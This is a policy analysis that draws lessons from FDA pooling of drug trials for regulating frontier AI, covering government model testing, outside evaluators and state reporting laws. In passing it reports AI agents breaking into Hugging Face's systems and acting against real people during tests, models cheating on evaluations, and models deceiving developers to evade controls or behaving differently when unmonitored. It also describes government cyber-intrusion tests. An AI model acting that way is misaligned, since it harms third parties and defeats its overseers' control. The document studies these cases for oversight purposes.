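AI developers mostly choose which tests to run on their models and which results to publish. Drug companies once had the same freedom. In 1937 an American company made a liquid version of a drug for strep throat, and its laboratory checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance before shipping it around the country. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI models, nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors reported deaths. Nobody knew of the danger, though a simple test would have revealed it. The next year, Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

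FDA staff describe their own records in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009). They explain that federal law requires the agency to review in advance any study that tests an unlicensed drug on people in the United States. The same applies to a drug already on sale if the company wants to use the results commercially, for example to support a new use. Companies therefore have to disclose a trial before anyone knows the result, and the FDA has a record of virtually every company trial on people in the country. It can combine these records across all the makers of a type of drug.

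### What doctors read and what the FDA read

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with the journal articles doctors could read about the same trials. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that Turner's group thought conveyed a positive result. Readers could recognise only the remaining three as disappointing.

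A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. Turner and his colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles, journals had rejected them, or both. (Whether a company's funding also affects the results of its trials is a separate question.)

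Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, found some improvement in 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The published articles matched the FDA's conclusions on all 15 positive trials and on 7 of the other 15. Among the older drugs, they had matched on only roughly a tenth of the trials that were not positive. Turner and colleagues think the FDA gets a truer picture because it receives each trial's protocol, the plan for what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it, before the trial starts. A company therefore cannot later hide the trial from the FDA or switch to a measure that gives a better result.

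In one example from Turner and colleagues, the FDA judged two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine negative. The trial researchers published them only as a combined analysis, which used a different method to account for patients who dropped out and found a statistically significant effect. When Turner's team combined the two trials using the results in the FDA's reviews, the effect was not significant. Pooling can mislead if an interested party chooses which trials to pool and how to analyze them.

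The FDA had the full record of some of these drugs for 20 years, while journals gave doctors a more flattering one. Even researchers who asked for the FDA's files did not get everything. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used the agency's files on six antidepressants, which omitted the average improvement in nine failed trials. The researchers found the figures for four of those trials on a website that the manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had created to settle a lawsuit.

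### The arithmetic of a rare harm

Besides correcting an overly favorable picture of drugs, pooling companies' trials can reveal harms that no single company could detect. In a hypothetical example, a harm affects 1 in 1,000 people who take a placebo and 2 in 1,000 who take any drug of a certain type. Each company gives its drug to 2,000 people and a placebo to another 2,000.

| | One company | Ten companies pooled |
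|---|---|---|
| People taking the drug and the placebo | 2,000 and 2,000 | 20,000 and 20,000 |
| Expected cases on the drug and the placebo | 4 and 2 | 40 and 20 |
| Chance that the drug group has no more cases than the placebo group | 27% | Under 1% |
| Chance of a statistically significant increase | About 5% | About two-thirds |

Two or three of the ten companies would probably see no increase. The others would see a few extra cases and could reasonably put them down to chance. No company would be hiding anything, and none would learn much by studying its own results more closely.

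Pooling works in this example because all ten drugs cause the harm. If only one did, the pool would contain about 22 cases on the drugs and 20 on placebo, a difference too small to reveal the dangerous drug. In terms of Shavell's model, pooling helps a regulator learn about the risk that all firms share but can hide the risk specific to one firm. The regulator therefore also has to compare companies with each other, which takes more cases than pooling does.

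### Antidepressants and suicidal behaviour

The numbers worked in much the same way in the FDA's investigation of antidepressants. Doctors had debated for decades whether the drugs could make some patients suicidal early in treatment. The debate intensified in 1990, when a Harvard psychiatrist and his colleagues described six adults who they thought had become suicidal because of Prozac. Prozac's manufacturer, Lilly, pooled its own trials and found no sign of the problem. In 1991, a majority of the FDA's advisers concluded that there was no clear evidence of an increased risk in adults (Laughren, 2006, *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)*).

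The first warning came in May 2003 from GSK, which told the FDA that its pooled trials of another antidepressant, paroxetine, in children and adolescents showed a statistically significant increase in suicidal behaviour. The FDA then asked the makers of eight other drugs to search their records in the same way, which GSK could not have done. It later asked them to search more widely, because its staff suspected that the companies had missed some cases. The companies had also used the label "possibly suicide-related" for very different events, so ten experts assembled by Columbia University reclassified the cases without knowing which patients had taken a placebo.

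The FDA pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo, and no patient died by suicide. Only one trial showed a statistically significant increase by itself, and four had no cases. In October 2004, the FDA ordered manufacturers to add a warning to every antidepressant, including those whose trials had shown nothing unusual.

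Lawsuits would have dealt badly with this harm. Stone and colleagues estimated that young patients on the drugs had 1.95 times the risk of those on placebo. Of every 195 patients who became suicidal while taking a drug, about 100 would have done so anyway, so the chance that the drug was responsible in any one case was 95 in 195, or 49%. A civil court asks whether the drug more likely than not caused the injury, so every family without other evidence would narrowly lose, although the drugs had nearly doubled the number of cases.

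The FDA next pooled 372 trials with 99,231 adults. Most of the trials had never been published, and the articles on the rest seldom mentioned suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The drugs showed no increase in risk across all adults, but their effect depended strongly on age. Among psychiatric patients under 25, 1.3% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 0.8% on placebo. Among those aged 65 or over, the figures were 0.3% and 1.0%, so the drugs seemed to protect them.

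Other researchers had missed this. One group used summaries that companies had sent to the British regulator, and its average results were almost identical to the FDA's, but it could not divide patients by age without their individual records. Lilly's pool from 1991 may have been sound too, since the danger was concentrated in young people and the FDA's data also suggested that Prozac lowered the risk for adults on average.

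Even this pool was small for some questions. The finding that the drugs raised the risk of suicidal *behaviour* in patients under 25 rested on 40 cases, and the margin of error ran from almost no increase to a fivefold one. Only eight people in the 372 trials died by suicide, far too few to show whether the drugs affected the number of suicides.

### A lawsuit about one drug and a warning about another

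GSK's trials of paroxetine in young people also led to the lawsuit that led the company to set up its website. *GSK's Avandia and Heart Attacks*, by the American advocacy group Community Catalyst, says New York's attorney general sued GSK for concealing the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles With N.Y* reports the company agreed to pay $2.5 million and to post the results of past trials on a public register by the end of 2005.

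The register soon mattered for a drug unrelated to the suit. GSK sold rosiglitazone, a type 2 diabetes treatment, as Avandia, and sales reached $3.2 billion in 2006. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski pooled data from 42 trials with 27,847 patients. Many of the trials were unpublished, and their results came from the register. Patients who had taken rosiglitazone had 43% higher odds of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%).

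*Rosiglitazone: a case of regulatory hubris* reports that small studies before approval had already shown regulators an excess of events such as heart attacks that was close to statistical significance. The FDA approved the drug, while the European authorities insisted that GSK run a large trial, called RECORD, after approval. GSK also pooled its own trials in 2005 under pressure from the World Health Organization. A company can pool its own trials whenever it likes, so outsiders in this case needed access to GSK's results more than a way to combine several companies' data.

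After Nissen and Wolski published, the FDA added its most prominent kind of warning to rosiglitazone in 2007 and restricted its use in 2010, and Europe took it off the market. But the evidence was more fragile than those decisions suggest, because heart attacks were so rare that the result depended on how statisticians treated trials with few or no cases. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warned that such choices can change the results substantially. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of this family of drugs, reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under other, arguably more appropriate corrections.

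A larger set of 54 trials, presented to the FDA in 2010, had similar problems. According to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, 15 of them recorded no major heart problem or stroke in any group. In two-thirds of the trials, the comparison group had a higher dropout rate than the rosiglitazone group. That could have made rosiglitazone look worse, because researchers had less time to observe heart attacks in the comparison group. Adding more trials with the same fault would have made the estimate more precise without removing any such bias.

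The RECORD trial randomly assigned 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone or to standard drugs, each alongside other treatment, and followed them for an average of 5.5 years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that rates of hospital admission or death from heart and circulatory disease were almost the same in both groups. The FDA asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to reassess the data, and lifted the restrictions on rosiglitazone after Duke confirmed the original findings.

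RECORD's results were consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in heart attacks to a 63% increase, so they did not rule out the 43% increase Nissen and Wolski had found. They did make a large overall risk to the heart unlikely. Pooling trials was a good way to raise the alarm, but learning more required a trial designed for the purpose. That trial existed only because European regulators had demanded it before anyone was sure there was a problem.

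A public official, not an injured patient seeking compensation, brought the lawsuit that opened the records, because of what the company had allegedly concealed. The duty to publish mattered far more than the $2.5 million. In 2012, GSK settled with 38 state attorneys general who alleged that it had promoted Avandia illegally. BioCentury's *GlaxoSmithKline endocrine/metabolic news* (2012) reports that the company agreed to pay $90 million and to post summaries of its diabetes trials within eight months of completing the main part of each one.

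### What the FDA does not see

The FDA depends on companies to search their own records. For the adult antidepressant study, it gave them a list of words to look for, such as "overdose" and "jump", and checked their lists of trials against its own files. Because there were so many cases, the companies, not the FDA, arranged for raters to classify them. The raters did not know which patients had taken a drug, which limits bias, but they would not have seen any case that a company never recorded.

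Trials also differ from ordinary use. Most trials in the adult study lasted eight to ten weeks, while many patients take antidepressants for years, and researchers rarely admit the people at greatest risk of suicide to placebo trials. After approval, the FDA relies more on reports from doctors, patients and companies. It received a very large number of reports about Prozac and suicide around 1990, but Laughren writes that the pattern clearly followed the publicity. Nobody could calculate a rate from these reports, because they do not include the number of people who took the drug without harm.

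Prozac had been on sale for almost 17 years when the FDA demonstrated the risk to young patients. The agency could legally have asked for the data much earlier, but it asked only after GSK reported a problem. The right to see every company's data therefore helps only if the regulator thinks to use it.

### What would carry over to frontier models

*Certified Safe* proposes approval before release for frontier models too, though it borrows mainly from aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The paper argues that this would narrow the gap between what developers know and what government knows, and that it is practical because few companies can afford to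 train such models. A regulator that handled every application would also see every developer's failures.

But approval requires a test that a product can pass. In a depression trial, researchers compare the rating-scale scores of patients on the drug with those of patients on a placebo after several weeks. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it is very difficult to specify a complete list of requirements for a frontier model and to find reliable experiments for each. A model also has no single intended use, whereas the FDA approves a drug for particular illnesses. A drug's risk depends on who takes it. In the FDA's adult pool, suicidal thoughts or behaviour were nearly eight times as common in the psychiatric trials as in the others. The same model might answer a pharmacy's customers, write software and tutor children, and evidence about one use would be of little help in judging the others.

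These objections are strong against approving a model the way the FDA approves a drug, but much weaker against pooling. None of the antidepressant trials was designed to measure suicidal behaviour. The FDA found the harm afterwards in records that companies had kept for other reasons, once independent experts had classified the cases consistently. A regulator could do the same with transcripts of AI models misbehaving in tests. Developers define serious misbehaviour differently, but experts who did not know which company had made each model could apply one definition to all the transcripts. The regulator would need the transcripts themselves, because experts can't reclassify cases from a company's summary score.

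It would also be useful for developers to file their test protocols in advance. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A developer that could choose the method after seeing the results could pick the one that gave the answer it wanted, much as the researchers who combined the two desvenlafaxine trials found a significant effect by changing the method. Developers run far more tests than drug companies run trials, so filing a protocol for every test would be impractical, but a regulator could require it for the tests used to decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards.

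Unlike drug companies, AI developers usually don't need each other's data to find a fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks. In a test the size of OpenAI's replay of its employees' tasks, such a fault would appear about 54 times. Developers need each other's data much more for questions that require human participants, such as whether a model helps a beginner in a biology laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to answer that question. Pooling four trials of that size would have given roughly an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, if they used the same tasks and similar models.

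Similar models may be hard to find, because developers replace them so quickly. The FDA ordered its warning 17 months after GSK reported the problem, and the drugs had not changed in that time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two months after Claude Opus 5. By the time a regulator had pooled the evidence on one generation of models, those models might be in use only where somebody had downloaded the files. Pooled findings would last longer if they concerned something that carries over between generations, such as a type of safeguard that fails for every developer. Government institutes that test several companies' models can look for such patterns.

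A regulator could demand protocols and full results without having the power to refuse a release, so it wouldn't first have to decide what counts as safe. But drug companies cooperate with the FDA because they can't sell a new drug without its approval. American law also requires them to post trial results publicly. The penalty for failing to do so is only a fine, and Turner and colleagues report that more than $5 billion in these fines has accrued and remains uncollected.

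## Government testing of models from several AI companies

AI developers don't have to tell a regulator about every test they run, as drug companies do with their trials, but some governments have begun testing the models themselves. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of its science ministry, and the United States has a small centre in its Department of Commerce. The European Commission has the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. With the companies' cooperation, any of these bodies could run the same test on rival models with the safeguards switched off. A developer can do that only with its own models and those it can download.

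### How far open-weight models lag behind

A government tester can compare models from different companies, as the AI Security Institute did when it tested the cyberattack skills of leading open-weight and closed models. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

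A closed developer could have downloaded both models, but it could have compared them only with its own unguarded models, so it couldn't have told whether they trailed the whole industry or just itself. The size of the gap matters because it is roughly how long a closed developer's safeguards can keep a capability away from criminals. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the gap stayed the same, a model with similar skills would become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from two models and one kind of skill, so it could easily be months out. It does suggest that making OpenAI guard Astra more carefully, whether by lawsuit or by rule, would keep those skills from criminals for a limited time.

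### A test that took five months to build

AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network in an exercise called The Last Ones. No publicly released model had completed that exercise before April, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report. AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

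The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models tested with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took five hours, which is the figure that made the headlines. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

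Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. They therefore started roughly where an intruder would be after getting inside, and no human security team was defending the network. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI still regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

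AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached its Critical level. That confirmation is useful because Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI had already chosen the more cautious rating, and an outside test would be more useful if it showed that a developer had rated its model too low.

The results also show that a government tester can be as surprised as everyone else. AISI has tested models from several companies and repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, but it still expected Zero Energy to last much longer. It quickly discovered what the new models could do, but it had not known in advance.

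Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network. They probably are, but this is a weak comparison between companies because Mythos Preview was tested eight months earlier on an easier test, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. All three models in the published Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, which could have built a similar test to measure how much its own models had improved. AISI plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy.

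Zero Energy may not be much use for ranking them. Both Astra models passed every run, so they now differ only in time and cost. To compare companies, AISI needs tests that the best models sometimes fail, and enough runs to rule out luck. Suppose that one company's model completes 4 of 12 runs and another's completes 8. If both models actually succeeded half the time, a gap at least that large would still appear about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of one third and two thirds, AISI would need about 35 runs of each model. If these cost as much as the Astra runs did, the total would be roughly $6,000 to $15,000 per model. The larger expense is building a network that will still be hard when the next models arrive, and the models solved this one the first time AISI used it.

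The results may be most useful to the owners of real networks. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that they don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and disconnect old systems they can't monitor or update. Potential victims of a cyberattack can take precautions themselves, unlike in Shavell's model, where only the firm that causes the harm can prevent it. They may trust a government's warning more than a developer's, because a developer's claim that its model is dangerous can also serve as advertising.

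### Seventeen days without access

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. They credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

AISI lost access to new models twice in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI, although it had given access to American testers. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had kept the model from every organisation outside the United States. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House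 had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The British government got the request reversed after 17 days. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for the change. He was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

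AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, but it could not run the same tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before that model's launch two days earlier. British officials therefore had their own evidence about the OpenAI model but not about its closest rival, and a gap like this can spoil a comparison.

A voluntary scheme also makes it hard to tell why a developer stayed away. If every developer were free to take part, officials could reasonably suspect an absent one of hiding a bad result. But a developer may also stay away because the White House asked it to, it fears leaks or it is short of time, and a company with something to hide could give any of these reasons. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with voluntary disclosure. Nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

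AISI has also had to limit its own testing, pausing its riskiest cyber tests after its AI agents acted against real people in an incident it reported in August (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By 1 October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its testing.

### What American agencies have and what they publish

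The American centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also works through voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agreements cover testing before release for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

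In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added another route for government testing. It told national security and other agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, this stops short of licensing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the section of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

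In principle, this gives the United States the best view of the models of any government, because most of the leading developers are American and one set of officials can judge all their models by the same standard. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects to this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), because no outside expert could catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments.

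The testing centre is small. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its research on how safely particular systems perform, and two unnamed former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to the White House informally. On 16 October, the centre did join the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in publishing advice on handling incidents with AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. That document sets out good practice and does not report how any company's model performed.

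The new framework is even less transparent. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies involved. A White House spokesperson argued that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

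On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's list of the records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), includes the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a draft of the executive order that discusses legal authority. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege.

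The other 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, all but one of them emails. They name the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government took those names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. The list therefore shows two things the administration had not announced: officials had already treated at least one model as covered, and they held commercial information that companies would not normally show their competitors. It doesn't show how many models they tested or whether they compared them.

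The American government has mostly declined to publish what it learns, and its order disclaims the power to require a licence. It can still warn developers privately and influence who gets early access. That influence may be considerable, because earlier in 2026 the administration stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, and a company might now hesitate to refuse a nominally voluntary review. But informal pressure creates no standard that courts, rivals or customers could check.

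### Europe has the stronger law

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers that neither AISI nor the American centre has. The AI Office can demand documents from a company that provides a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk to the whole EU, it can test the model and require access to it, including its source code. From August 2026, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

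In May, before the Commission could impose fines, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access. A spokesperson would not confirm that the Commission had asked for access and could not say which EU body would receive OpenAI's model. By then AISI, which had no legal power, had tested Mythos directly.

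AISI's lack of enforcement power may partly explain this. AISI gives developers free expert help in finding weaknesses they can fix before release, and it can't fine them for what it finds. Giving the same model to the AI Office means giving evidence to the body that enforces the law. Anthropic may also have trusted AISI's security more. When a journalist asked how the Commission would protect a model from theft, the spokesperson promised only to take the necessary precautions.

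Compulsory access would stop companies from opting out, but their engineers might then help less, and testers need that help to bring out a model's full abilities. A government could reduce this problem by separating the laboratory that tests models from the office that imposes fines, and by promising that the laboratory's findings would not automatically become evidence of a violation. The AI Act applies only to models that companies put on the EU market, so a developer that kept a dangerous model away from European customers might never have to show it to the AI Office.

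### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they could see far more than a government laboratory testing a finished model. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first such evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

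Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had since sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by the 8th. Anthropic said the report did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

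AI companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to their competitors. One measure under discussion would bar anyone from working inside two developers at once. The fear is reasonable, but the rule would prevent evaluators from comparing companies' models, which is what makes outside evaluators most valuable. An evaluator such as Faculty might come to understand Anthropic's risks very well without learning whether OpenAI had the same ones. A waiting period between companies would be no better, because the models would have changed by the time the evaluator moved. A government could solve this by receiving the evaluators' reports from every company, since it doesn't sell a competing model.

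Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to stay two days but spent six over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the records and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Like the expert witnesses in Ramakrishnan's account, an evaluator that embarrasses one company may lose work with all of them. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and be protected from retaliation.

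The transcripts matter because final scores can hide dangerous behavior. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September, made independent evaluation one of its four measures but did not explain how to carry it out. In December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the January date. Each company's audit would produce a separate account, and the White House's summary, as Reuters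 reports it, names nobody who would compare them.

### Whether developers could pool their own knowledge

Developers could compare findings without a government, most naturally through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. The Forum could also use the same tests across companies. AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other governments' institutes and independent evaluators already use it.

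Some knowledge is easy for AI companies to share. If criminals find a phrase that defeats one company's safeguards, they will probably try it on the others, so each company gains by warning the others and hopes they will do the same.

A company has much less reason to share information about a fault in its own model. The news might help a competitor win customers, and a written warning could turn up later in a lawsuit. The company also has to define a fault before anyone can count the cases. Companies therefore seem likely to share information about outside attackers but much less likely to share evidence of their own models' misbehaviour, which is what an outsider most needs to compare. If they agreed among themselves to delay a release in response, competition authorities might object.

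The American government runs a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, in which AI companies can take part. It might overcome some of this reluctance, because the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects what companies submit. Protect Democracy asked for the terms on which companies take part, but the government's list of records contains nothing described that way. The October advice from the three American agencies defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules, excluding cases where an attacker gave the agent its instructions. If every company used this definition, somebody could add up their counts.

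### What governments know now

AISI has already pooled some knowledge of cyberattacks by testing closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as open-weight ones. It can tell network owners things they would otherwise have to take a developer's word for. American officials may know more, but they are too secretive for outsiders to judge. The AI Office has the legal power to learn as much as AISI or the Americans, but in May the Commission still had no access to Mythos.

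There is much less public evidence of pooling for other hazards. The trial by Hong and colleagues used models from three companies, but it couldn't measure how much each of them helped, and no government ran it. Testing a finished model from outside can't show how it behaves when it detects no monitoring, so governments would need to see developers' records as well as their models.

This affects the choice between liability and rules. For cyberattacks, a government can already know enough to base a rule on a common test. It could require extra safeguards from any company whose model passes, without relying on the company's own rating. But the rule would depend on testing every leading model, and a British law could not guarantee that, because a developer could keep its model out of Britain, much as Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States. Only the United States could compel all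 the American developers to submit their models, and the executive order that set up its testing makes submission voluntary.

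## Reports that the law requires from AI developers

A government that cannot make developers submit their models for testing may still be able to make them report what they know. The European Union and California already require such reports, New York will from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will phase in its requirements during 2027 and 2028. How much a regulator learns depends on which facts the law covers and whether anyone can check them.

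### What three American states require

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires these large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, which can be part of the system card. They must send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

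In all three laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

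New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) differ from California's law mainly in the following ways.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
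| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year, from 2027 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
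| First public report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In California, developers have 15 days to report an incident, counted from the day they discover it. In New York and Illinois, they have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so they can't wait for their own investigation to finish before reporting.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and gets the same fee whatever it finds. But it checks whether the developer has followed the law, not whether its models are safe. The developer publishes a redacted audit report, and the state is entitled only to a redacted copy.

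The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and theft of a model's files if that leads to injury or death. It covers near misses only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

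The pharmacy's customer who took too high a dose would not appear in any of these reports. A foreign intelligence service's theft of a model's files would not appear either, until somebody got hurt. A break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face would count only if it did enormous damage or if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The FDA found the danger of antidepressants by combining events from many trials that had seemed unremarkable within each trial. State officials, by contrast, will see only the worst AI incidents, which will probably be too few to show a pattern.

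### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model and places extra duties on providers of the most advanced models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission, these providers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Act also requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) treats the code as part of the Act's reliance on industry to regulate itself.

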